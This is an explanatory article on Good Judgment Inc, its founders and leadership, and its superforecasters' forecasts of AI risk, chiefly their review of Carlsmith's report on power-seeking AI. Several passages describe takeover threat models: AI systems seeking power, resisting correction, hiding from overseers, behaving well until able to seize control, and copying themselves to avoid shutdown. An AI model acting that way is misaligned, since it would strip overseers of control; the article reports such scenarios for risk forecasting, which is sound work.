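# The leadership of Good Judgment Inc and its forecasts about AI

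## What is Good Judgment Inc, and who founded and leads it?

Good Judgment Inc is an American company that sells probability forecasts of world events and teaches other organisations to make their own. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers founded it with colleagues from the Good Judgment Project, the university research team they led, which won a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015. The firm's forecasters are "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of accuracy, some of whom took part in the tournament. Warren Hatch, a former Wall Street investor who joined the project as a volunteer, has been chief executive since October 2019. The firm forecasts politics, economics, public health and technology. Its technology work includes a contract to forecast AI for Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker.

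### The tournament

Tetlock had spent years scoring the predictions of political experts. Entrepreneur repeats the joke that the average expert did about as well as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, set out to learn whether anyone could do better. It paid five university groups to compete, using any mix of methods. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) says the questions resembled the daily work of intelligence analysts. They included whether navies would clash in the South China Sea and whether the gap between Spanish and German bond yields would widen.

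There were about 500 such questions over four years. Groups that missed IARPA's accuracy targets dropped out, and after two years only the Good Judgment Project remained, according to Entrepreneur's *Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters* (2021). Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* reports that the project had reached the final year's target by the end of the first year.

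IARPA picked the winner by Brier score, which is still the usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, take the probability that the forecaster gave to "yes", subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result. Then average over all the questions. In symbols, with forecast $f$ and outcome $o$, the score on one question is

$$b = (f - o)^2$$

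If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last the month, and it does, that forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the same forecaster gives a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, and it doesn't, that forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The average is 0.065. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the forecaster had put the rate cut at 95%, that forecast would have scored about 0.90 and raised the average to 0.47.

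Published scores are not always directly comparable, because the formula has two versions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* uses the one above. An older version adds the squared gap for "no" to the squared gap for "yes", which doubles every score on a yes-or-no question. On that scale, the forecaster in the example gets 0.13, and always answering 50% gets 0.5. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* uses the doubled scale in its examples.

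### Why the project won

The project ran experiments on its volunteers, and it didn't have much data or many statistical models for most of its questions.

Mellers thinks selection helped the most. The project recruited 3,200 volunteers for its first year, scored them, and put the top 2% (on those figures, about 64 people) into elite teams for the next, repeating the process each year. If these forecasters had simply been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that this did not happen in either of two consecutive years. That is fairly strong evidence of skill, though having better teammates may also have helped. Mellers told Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* that joining these teams was like putting the members on steroids.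 They corrected one another's mistakes and shared articles.

The effects of training and teamwork are easier to isolate, because the project assigned ordinary forecasters to different conditions and compared them. The training was a short online course that taught people to look for several classes of similar past events, to average across polls or models, and to watch for overconfidence. Each year, trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. In all four years, forecasters randomly assigned to online teams of roughly 10 to 15 beat those working alone. AI Impacts puts the advantage of ordinary teams over the plain wisdom of the crowd at about 10%.

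*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, credited training and teams with making people better forecasters. A later re-analysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, disputes this on the ground that the 2014 analysis did not control for some features of the method. It used an item response model, a statistical tool that examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The gains from training and teamwork are therefore less certain than the tournament victory. The dispute matters more for the firm's workshops than for its forecasts, which depend mainly on picking the right people.

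The project also combined forecasts mathematically. It began by taking the mean or median of everyone's forecasts, then gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Finally, it "extremized" the result, which means moving it further from 50%. For example, a weighted average of 70% might become 90%.

Extremizing, which moves an average forecast closer to 0% or 100%, corrects for evidence that averaging discards. Suppose three forecasters start from even odds, and each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew all three would reach odds of about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The plain average is still 70%. If all three had read the same newspaper article instead, 70% would be right. Mellers and colleagues found that large crowds of independent forecasters needed heavy extremizing, ordinary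 teams needed less, and superforecaster teams needed none, because their members had already told each other what they knew.

They also describe a later model that splits forecasting error into bias (leaning consistently one way), lack of information, and noise (random scatter in people's judgments). Superforecasters know more than other forecasters, and their judgments are also less noisy. More than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and selection came from reducing noise, which surprised the researchers because they had expected training to work mainly by correcting bias.

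According to the project's own figures, quoted by AI Impacts, it beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and its university rivals by 30% to 70%. Entrepreneur gives a margin of 50% over the control group in the fourth year, so the exact margin is less reliable than the finding that the project won. Its most famous result is that it beat, by 25% or 30%, a prediction market inside the intelligence community where professional analysts with access to secrets traded. That result is also the hardest for an outsider to check, since the market was not public.

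*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) summarises a narrower comparison from Chris Karvetski's 2021 study of a decade of Good Judgment data. Pooled forecasts from superforecasters had an error score of 0.146, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for pooled forecasts from everybody else. Karvetski is a data scientist at the firm, so the company was measuring its own product, but a gap of that sort fits what the academic papers found.

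*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* also points out that skill at forecasting tournament questions, which have precise wording and a closing date, may not carry over to the many questions people most want answered that have neither. This limit is relevant to everything the firm has since said about AI.

### From research team to company

The firm grew out of the project before the tournament ended. The Org's *Terry M*, a profile of co-founder Terry Murray, lists Murray's role at the firm as starting in November 2014, several months before the project finished.

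Good Judgment has three main sources of income, according to Popular Science: consulting, training workshops and access to the superforecasters. The option that takes clients less effort is FutureFirst, a subscription to forecasts the superforecasters are already making. Good Judgment advertises more than 70 current questions on it, with daily updates and written commentary. Clients can also commission forecasts on their own problems, which usually have to be rewritten first. Eva Chen, the firm's chief scientist, told Popular Science that staff work with a client to write a cluster of questions, each narrow enough to score, that together bear on what the client wants to know. For example, a company that wants to know whether a market is turning against it may get forecasts on three or four questions with set dates about sales and surveys, and must then draw its own conclusion about the market.

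Good Judgment runs a two-day public workshop that is open to anybody. Its *Test your prediction skills*, a student competition that offers tickets as prizes, values a place at $1,250. The company also runs private workshops for organisations and a programme called Staffcasting, which finds and trains good forecasters among a client's employees.

Good Judgment's *Forecasting Services* puts the number of professional superforecasters at nearly 200. Karvetski's study implies a similar figure, since about 1.5% of 14,300 participants had reached the superforecaster standard. One way to become a professional is through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website where anyone can enter probabilities, explain them, and compare their scores with the crowd's. Good Judgment says the site's top performers can compete for a chance to turn professional.

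Each autumn the firm looks for recruits among the site's users. It asks for forecasts on at least 100 questions, not necessarily in one year, according to its published rules as quoted by a commenter on the play-money betting page *Will I (@Bayesian) be a superforecaster before 2027?*. The firm then weighs many measures of performance, so no single score guarantees a place.

"Superforecaster" is also the firm's trademark. In the tournament, it meant someone in the top 2% of a year's forecasters. Strictly, it now means someone the project picked or the firm has since certified. A person with a superb record on another forecasting site doesn't qualify, though newspapers may use the word for them. The restriction serves a commercial purpose, but Konstantinos Nikolopoulos of Durham University Business School objects to it on practical grounds. Nikolopoulos accepts that the method works but complains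 that there are too few superforecasters and that finding them takes too long. In a nine-month trial with 314 people, Nikolopoulos and colleagues found two forecasters of that standard and concluded that most organisations could run such a search in-house.

The firm's own record of head-to-head contests, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, includes a win by 100 superforecasters over systems that combined machine learning with forecasts from more than 1,000 people. But Hatch told Popular Science that superforecasters add little where public probabilities already exist, as with oil prices, or where the decisive facts are secret.

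### Who runs it

Hatch had left the bank Morgan Stanley to set up a small investment firm when, around 2011, he read Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*. He went to Tetlock's website to see how the research had progressed, found an invitation to forecast world events, and signed up for fun. The researchers moved the best members of his team to elite teams. Hatch noticed that these forecasters kept disappearing and began to copy their habits, writing out reasons for each forecast and revising when news came in. In the second year, he received an invitation to join an elite team.

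Hatch later became president of the firm. He became chief executive on 1 October 2019, according to a press release reproduced in the blog post *good judgement formalizes* (2019). In the release, Tetlock welcomed the appointment and cited Hatch's academic training in international politics and history and his years on Wall Street. Murray, his predecessor as chief executive, is now a senior advisor.

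The firm's team page, as it stood on 20 March 2026 in the copy behind Longterm Wiki's *Our Team*, lists four people as management:

| Name | Post |
|---|---|
| Warren Hatch | Chief executive |
| David Wayrynen | Co-founder and chief technology officer |
| Anna Zeng | Chief legal officer |
| Terry L. Murray | Co-founder and senior advisor |

Below them, Chen is chief scientist, Karvetski and Phillip Rescober are senior data scientists, and Allison Ball, Brian Hatch and Ryan Adler are managing directors. Good Judgment appointed Tom Anzur chief commercial officer in August 2020, but the page lists no one in that post.

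Several of these people were involved in the tournament. Murray managed the Good Judgment Project at Berkeley and co-wrote the 2014 paper on training and teams. Chen worked for one of the losing groups, watched the project beat it on question after question, and joined the winners partly to find out how. She concluded that Tetlock and Mellers had put their effort into the forecasters, rather than into clever algorithms for combining forecasts as her old team had.

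Tetlock and Mellers appear at the top of the page as co-founders, but not in the management list. Their names and research are a large part of what the firm sells. Hatch runs the business, and his name usually accompanies the firm's public statements, including those on AI.

### The Forecasting Research Institute

Good Judgment Inc is often confused with Tetlock's other organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). FRI is a separate non-profit that studies how to forecast better, particularly on long-range and catastrophic risks. It launched in 2022 with Josh Rosenberg as chief executive, and *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes Tetlock as its president. Good Judgment Inc earns its money from clients and trainees, while FRI depends on grants. Open Philanthropy, which hired Good Judgment Inc to forecast AI, has also funded FRI.

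So the two organizations share a founder and a funder, and often forecasters, because FRI recruits superforecasters for its studies. In a typical study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, FRI brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, from June to October 2022 to debate and quantify the dangers of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, FRI's follow-up on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, found that the two groups had done about equally well overall. FRI chose the questions, set the incentives and did the analysis, but press accounts of such results tend to credit the predictions only to "superforecasters", which makes them sound like Good Judgment's work.

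## What did its superforecasters predict about AI for Open Philanthropy?

Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated a 1% chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. They made the forecast between 2022 and 2023 while reviewing a report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated the same risk at 5%.

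### The commission

The project started in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed that November, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) took over. Open Philanthropy lists the contract at $231,000 and mentions an earlier one with the firm from March 2020. The contract covered forecasts on Carlsmith's questions, plus some on when AGI would arrive and whether it would ruin humanity's prospects. Carlsmith was an Open Philanthropy employee, so the funder was paying outsiders to check its own employee's work. Their estimate was lower than his, which makes it hard to argue that the funder was paying for agreement.

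In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, 10 of whom the firm classed as AI experts, read the report and answered a survey, each working alone. The firm then posted the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their forecasts, and 12 more superforecasters joined. After a last round of updates in spring 2023, the firm took the median of everyone's latest forecasts. It dates these final medians April 2023, while Carlsmith dates them May 2023.

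### The argument under review

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) focuses on what he calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, meaning that they pursue objectives using a model of the world. They are also strategically aware, meaning that the model includes a fairly accurate picture of what gaining power over people would do for them.

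The worry is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system with slightly wrong objectives would have a reason to acquire money and computing power, and to stop people from correcting it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

He breaks the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. The table shows his figures beside the superforecasters' medians from the stage when they worked alone and from the final round.

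| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, final, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
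| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

Carlsmith's overall figure comes from multiplying the six:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

In May 2022, before the superforecasters began, Carlsmith raised the 5% estimate to more than 10% without giving new figures for each premise. The two sides were therefore further apart than the usual comparison of 5% with 1% suggests.

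### Where the two sides part

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, thinking APS systems more likely, the incentives stronger and the technical problem harder. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four premises gives 13.5% for Carlsmith and 10.4% for the superforecasters' final medians, which are close. Besides the 1% figure, the superforecasters' answers therefore imply a roughly one-in-ten chance that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power that nobody meant them to have.

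Most of the disagreement is about whether humans could still contain AI systems that had already caused enormous damage. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is eight times the superforecasters' 5%. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises by his estimates for the last two gives about 4%, close to his overall estimate of 5%.

Carlsmith had earlier sent the report and a very similar survey to a dozen other reviewers, mostly philosophers and AI researchers. Eleven of them gave separate answers on premises 4 and 5, with medians of 65% and 50%. The superforecasters' estimates for these two premises were well below those of the earlier reviewers, who had thought about the subject for longer. The earlier reviewers weren't a random sample, since people who agree to review a report on AI risk may be more inclined to take the risk seriously. Even so, their median overall estimate was a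 little under 3%, so Carlsmith's estimate was high compared with theirs too.

### Why the medians don't multiply to 1%

The superforecasters' six final medians multiply to about 0.2%:

$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.58 \times 0.25 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 0.002$$

Their stated overall median was 1%, about five times as much. This gap can arise even if every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three people judge a two-step argument. Ann gives the steps 80% and 20%, Bob gives them 20% and 80%, and Cat gives them 20% and 20%. Their totals are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median total is 16%. But the median for each step is 20%, and 20% of 20% is 4%. The median may come from a different person on each question, so multiplying the medians for the steps needn't give the overall median.

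In the first stage, the gap went the other way. The six medians multiply to 0.9%, while the median of the stated totals was 0.3%. Between the rounds, the medians for the last three premises fell and the overall median rose. New members, discussion and seven or eight months of AI news (ChatGPT appeared in November 2022) all came between the two sets of figures, and the medians alone aren't enough to separate their effects.

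Some forecasters also gave totals that didn't follow from their own answers. One of the AI experts gave 90%, 80%, 95%, 40%, 15% and 10%, which multiply to about 0.4%, but stated a total of 15%. Another's answers multiply to 0.007%, but the stated total was 5%. In both cases the total is the same as, or very close to, the answer on disempowerment, so they may have read that question as asking for the overall chance rather than the chance given the earlier premises. Or they may have distrusted the multiplication.

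There are decent reasons to distrust it. Critics of arguments with many steps describe a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people who split a risk into stages end up with too low a number, partly because they fail to imagine that the earlier stages have really happened. By premise 5, the forecaster is supposed to picture a world where AI systems have already evaded control and done a trillion dollars of damage. That world probably has worse institutions, or more capable AI, than the forecaster would otherwise expect, which should raise the estimate for disempowerment. A forecaster who answers with today's world in mind will give too low an estimate.

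The survey directly asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a different number from estimating the risk in one go. If the fallacy affected their answers, their stated 1% reflects their views better than the 0.2% from multiplying. But the fallacy can't easily explain why they disagree with Carlsmith, who also multiplied his estimates for the same six stages.

### The spread among individuals

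The superforecasters also disagreed more than a single median shows. In the first stage, 18 of the 21 gave an overall probability as a plain number. Thirteen of these were 0.8% or lower, including several that were effectively zero. The other five were 5%, 5%, 7.7%, 12% and 15%.

The method of averaging matters a great deal with answers like these. The median of the 18 numerical answers is about 0.3% and the mean is about 2.6%. The firm's use of the median is normal and protects the result from a single wild answer. But five of the 18 answers were at or above Carlsmith's original 5%, and the median would have been the same if all five had been 50%.

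The three answers without a usable number were "less than 1%", "well below .5%" and "20% or around 0%". The forecaster who gave the last answer was probably unsure what the question meant, and others had the same difficulty. One AI expert gave two sets of forecasts, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged the two sets in the public spreadsheet.

The superforecasters classed as AI experts were no more worried than the others. The ten experts gave a median probability of 13.5% for high-impact failures, compared with 40% among the other eleven. The two groups gave about the same probability of disempowerment. The groups were small, and "expert" was the firm's label, so the difference could be chance. Still, the results make it harder to attribute the low forecasts to generalists who knew nothing about AI.

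### The reasons for low and high figures

The superforecasters reached low totals by different routes. One expert gave 100% to both the incentives and the difficulty of building safe systems, but 0.001% to high-impact failures. That person accepted that the technical problem was hard but evidently thought something would stop it from doing damage on that scale. Another expert gave 37.5% to high-impact failures and 0.1% to disempowerment, and so thought such failures were quite possible but very unlikely to lead to disempowerment.

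Carlsmith sets out much of the case for such confidence. To gain power, an AI system may need to hide from people looking for it, break into computers protected by the security of its day, and find enough hardware to run on. Even if it outperforms the best individual humans, it may not outperform large organisations with good technology, including AI that works as intended. Frightening early failures would also provoke a response, perhaps new laws, product recalls or an international ban. Humanity has held back before, for instance on human cloning, and nuclear weapons have spread less than Carlsmith would have predicted in 1950.

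Several of the earlier reviewers held this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a researcher at OpenAI, thought correction would be fairly easy unless AI improved explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. He put the probability of disempowerment at 20%. The philosopher David Thorstad was sceptical that humanity could lose power permanently, and put the probability at 0.5%. An anonymous reviewer expected early, smaller failures ("warning shots") to prevent trillion-dollar ones, and gave the trillion-dollar failures a 10% chance.

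The reviewers who gave high estimates doubted that anybody would respond properly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, put the probability of disempowerment at 95%. He pointed out that there are many ways not to get a useful warning shot, and he expected civilisation to respond badly to any it did get. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about AI, put the overall risk above 77%. He thought only systems within a narrow band of capability would produce failures that were both enormous and correctable, because weaker systems couldn't do that much damage and stronger ones couldn't be stopped.

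Carlsmith's view falls between these positions. Correction could fail if AI development becomes automated and leaves little time to learn from mistakes. It could also fail slowly, if safe systems cost more or do less than risky ones and careful developers lose out to careless ones. A system with long-term aims might behave well for years after its release, because it could be caught if it tried to seize power early.

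Another argument starts from base rates. New technologies have rarely threatened to end humanity, so a forecaster who treats AI as another new technology will start with a very low estimate of the risk. Some AI researchers object that AI is more like a new intelligent species, and that species have fared badly when a cleverer one arrived. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled their fate, and humans, unlike chimpanzees, can shape the minds that might replace them. Much of the disagreement over premises 4 and 5 may depend on which comparison a person starts with.

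A low figure may also partly reflect the deadline, since all the premises have to come true by 2070. If APS systems became feasible only in the 2060s, there would be little time for a trillion dollars of damage, let alone for permanent disempowerment.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a separate, later study by FRI of the same disagreement. Its 22 participants formed two groups. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned experts put it at 20%. Theoretical arguments did little to change the sceptics' minds, but they would have given weight to real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. This fits the Good Judgment project, where the superforecasters readily accepted that dangerous systems could be built but doubted the later steps, which had no precedent.

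The low figure on premise 6 seems odd at first, because it means doubting that permanently losing control of the future would be a catastrophe. One reason for doubt is that the AI systems in charge might build a good future. Aschenbrenner suggested that their values would probably be only subtly wrong and might even improve on human ones. Carlsmith rejects the most common version of this hope, that any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what is right and want it. Some forecasters may instead have taken "catastrophe" to mean extinction, which disempowerment needn't involve. In the first stage, the median on this premise was 20% among the AI experts and 96.5% among the others. A gap that wide suggests that the two groups interpreted the question differently or had very different ethics.

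### The questions about AGI

The superforecasters also gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% chance that loss of control over AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI existed by 2070.

The forecasts of 80% for APS systems by 2070 and only 40% for AGI are compatible, because the AGI question set a higher bar. An AGI had to be able to do roughly any human job for $25 an hour or less, whereas an APS system only needs to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power. An AI that outclassed every general and hacker but couldn't install a boiler would be an APS system but not AGI. Carlsmith's first premise also requires only that APS systems be possible and affordable, while AGI had to actually exist. Together, the two figures imply that in at least half of the futures where APS systems are feasible, AGI still doesn't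 exist by 2070. Carlsmith accepted that the figures were compatible but wondered whether the definitions justified such a large gap.

The 6% is also compatible with the 1%. Multiplying it by the 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, which is higher than 1% but covers another 130 years and any loss of control over AGI, not only the route through Carlsmith's six premises. The 6% is the better guide to these forecasters' view of AI risk over the longer run, though few people quote it.

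Superforecasters have since predicted earlier dates for AGI. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by 2026 they gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens. That implies about a 40% chance by 2047, the same probability the firm's group had given for 2070. FRI's definition excludes physical work and allows AI to cost up to five times as much as a human, so part of the shift comes from the wording.

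### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith published the results and wrote that they had changed his mind somewhat, but not a lot, for three main reasons. The written reviews hadn't persuaded him. He wasn't sure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers alone, particularly on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. And he already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

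The first reason is weaker than it looks, as Carlsmith partly concedes. Two people can know the same arguments and weigh them differently, and weighing arguments well may be what superforecasters do best. That skill may barely show in a written review, and the tournament winners earned their reputation by forecasting accurately rather than by writing persuasively. Still, some of their totals don't match their premises, which gives some reason to doubt that they understood what they were weighing.

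The second reason is sound, because nobody can compute a Brier score for a 2070 forecast until 2070. But Carlsmith has no record on long-range questions either.

The third reason is right in principle, but how much it excuses depends on how confidently he expected the result. Suppose he started at 10%, and that a higher answer from the superforecasters would have raised him to 15%. On average, evidence shouldn't be expected to move a person in either direction, because anyone who could foresee the move should have made it already. If he had thought a lower answer 80% likely, his estimate $x$ after getting one has to satisfy

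$$0.8x + 0.2 \times 15\% = 10\%$$

which gives 8.75%, a small change. If he had thought higher and lower answers equally likely, the same sum gives 5%, so he should have halved his estimate. Carlsmith made no forecast of the result in advance, though he believes he would have expected the superforecasters to come in lower. That makes a modest update reasonable, but it relies on his judgment after the fact.

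He added that premise 6 is largely a matter of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. That's fair, but replacing their 40% with his 95% only raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%, a tenth of his original estimate. The larger disagreement is over whether people could regain control after a disaster. That is an empirical question, so he has less reason to disregard the superforecasters on it.

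## What other AI forecasts have they made, and how accurate have they been?

Apart from the Open Philanthropy project, Good Judgment Inc has published few forecasts about AI. Most of the evidence on how well superforecasters predict AI comes from FRI, which found that they badly underestimated AI progress. On four AI milestones, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred. Specialists gave 24.6%, which was also too low.

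### The firm's own questions

Much of the firm's work for clients is private. In 2024, clients and FutureFirst subscribers put 151 questions to the superforecasters on the firm's own platform, according to its review of the year, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *Good Judgment’s 2024 in Review*. The firm had 1,132 questions live that year across all its platforms, including the public website. Outsiders can't score the 151 private questions or tell how many were about AI. The review also mentions work for the British government, but its example is a talk by Hatch on biological security.

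The firm's best-known public forecasts appear in The Economist's annual guide, *The World Ahead*. Good Judgment's *Full Marks from The Economist* reports that the superforecasters got all eight resolved questions in the 2023 edition right, on topics such as economic growth, elections and whether Vladimir Putin would be ousted. For 2025, Good Judgment's *What the superforecasters predict for major events in 2025* lists tariffs, three elections, Chinese inflation and the war in Ukraine. Good Judgment's *What the “superforecasters” predict for major events in 2026* adds a fuel transfer between two Starship spacecraft and the Nobel Peace Prize. None of these topics is AI, so this record is mostly evidence of the forecasters' accuracy on politics and economics.

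Good Judgment Open has questions about AI, but anyone can answer them, so the results shouldn't count for or against the superforecasters. Its *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) was about Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Good Judgment Open (2025) ran a similar question for the drug company Roche. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) was about a contest that uses abstract puzzles people can solve but AI systems had done poorly on.

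| Question | Crowd's last forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose model will lead Chatbot Arena on 30 September 2025? | Google 84%, OpenAI 10% | Google | 0.04 |
| Whose model will lead it on 14 November 2025? | Google 93%, OpenAI 3% | Google | 0.007 |
| Whose model will do best in the 2025 ARC Prize? | OpenAI 29%, "another organization" 28% | Another organization | 0.65 |

These scores add up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every option. Spreading the probability evenly over the seven options in the ARC question would have scored 0.86, so the crowd, which had just 23 members, did only a little better.

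The two good scores overstate the crowd's accuracy, because the forecasts were made just before the questions closed, and Google was already leading in late May. Forecasts made further ahead were much less certain. In January 2026, with ten months left, the crowd in Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) gave Google 41%, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14% and Anthropic 13%. Other questions are about the AI business. When Good Judgment Open's *Will shares of Anthropic trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025) opened on 5 December 2025, the crowd put the chance at 59%.

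### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's 2022 tournament had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. FRI gave prizes for accuracy and for persuasive written reasons. Accuracy is hard to reward when the outcome won't be known for decades, so on the long-range questions FRI used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

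The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the superforecasters gave 2.13%, about half their figure for a nuclear catastrophe on that scale. But when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce such risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

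The 0.38% is not far from the firm's 1%, given that the questions differ. Extinction is a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe, and the tournament's deadline was 30 years later.

The gap between the two groups may partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement treat AI risk as a priority. Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. In FRI's survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when FRI changed the format and the example answers. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but few have practice with numbers that small.

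Several participants complained that there was little real debate. One said that only about a third of the team joined the discussion, and that it was barely better than ordinary internet arguments. Another remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically impossible. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the persuasion phases, which lasted nearly three months, had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability, but the organisers had spread everyone over 59 questions. He also found that many superforecasters suspected AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

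A few people's recollections aren't enough to establish how 169 people behaved, and another participant said the best discussions came late. But if many teams hardly argued, the tournament is weak evidence that the two groups would still disagree after arguing seriously.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI's follow-up in April and May 2023 was a better test of that. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried participants. The two sides spent eight weeks reading, writing to each other and holding video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median worried participant spent 31.

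The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants didn't attribute even these changes to the arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that each group could summarise the other's case well, so laziness and misunderstanding probably don't explain the gap between their forecasts.

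The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to close, on average, about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. Much-debated questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes.

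The two groups had almost the same expectations about how capable AI would become. The sceptics saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the worried group saw an 88% chance. The groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

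The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, a collapse in population and widespread misery. Many sceptics therefore thought AI could go badly wrong but expected it to take centuries. The two groups disagree less about the long run than their forecasts for 2100 suggest.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

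By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
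| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these are treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

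That's a bad result, but it counts as less than four separate failures, because someone who expected AI in general to improve slowly would have got all four wrong for that one reason. The Olympiad question also asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could have an answer by 2025 only if AI won early. Early scoring tends to find errors in forecasts of slow progress first, because a forecast of fast progress can't be proved wrong until its date has passed.

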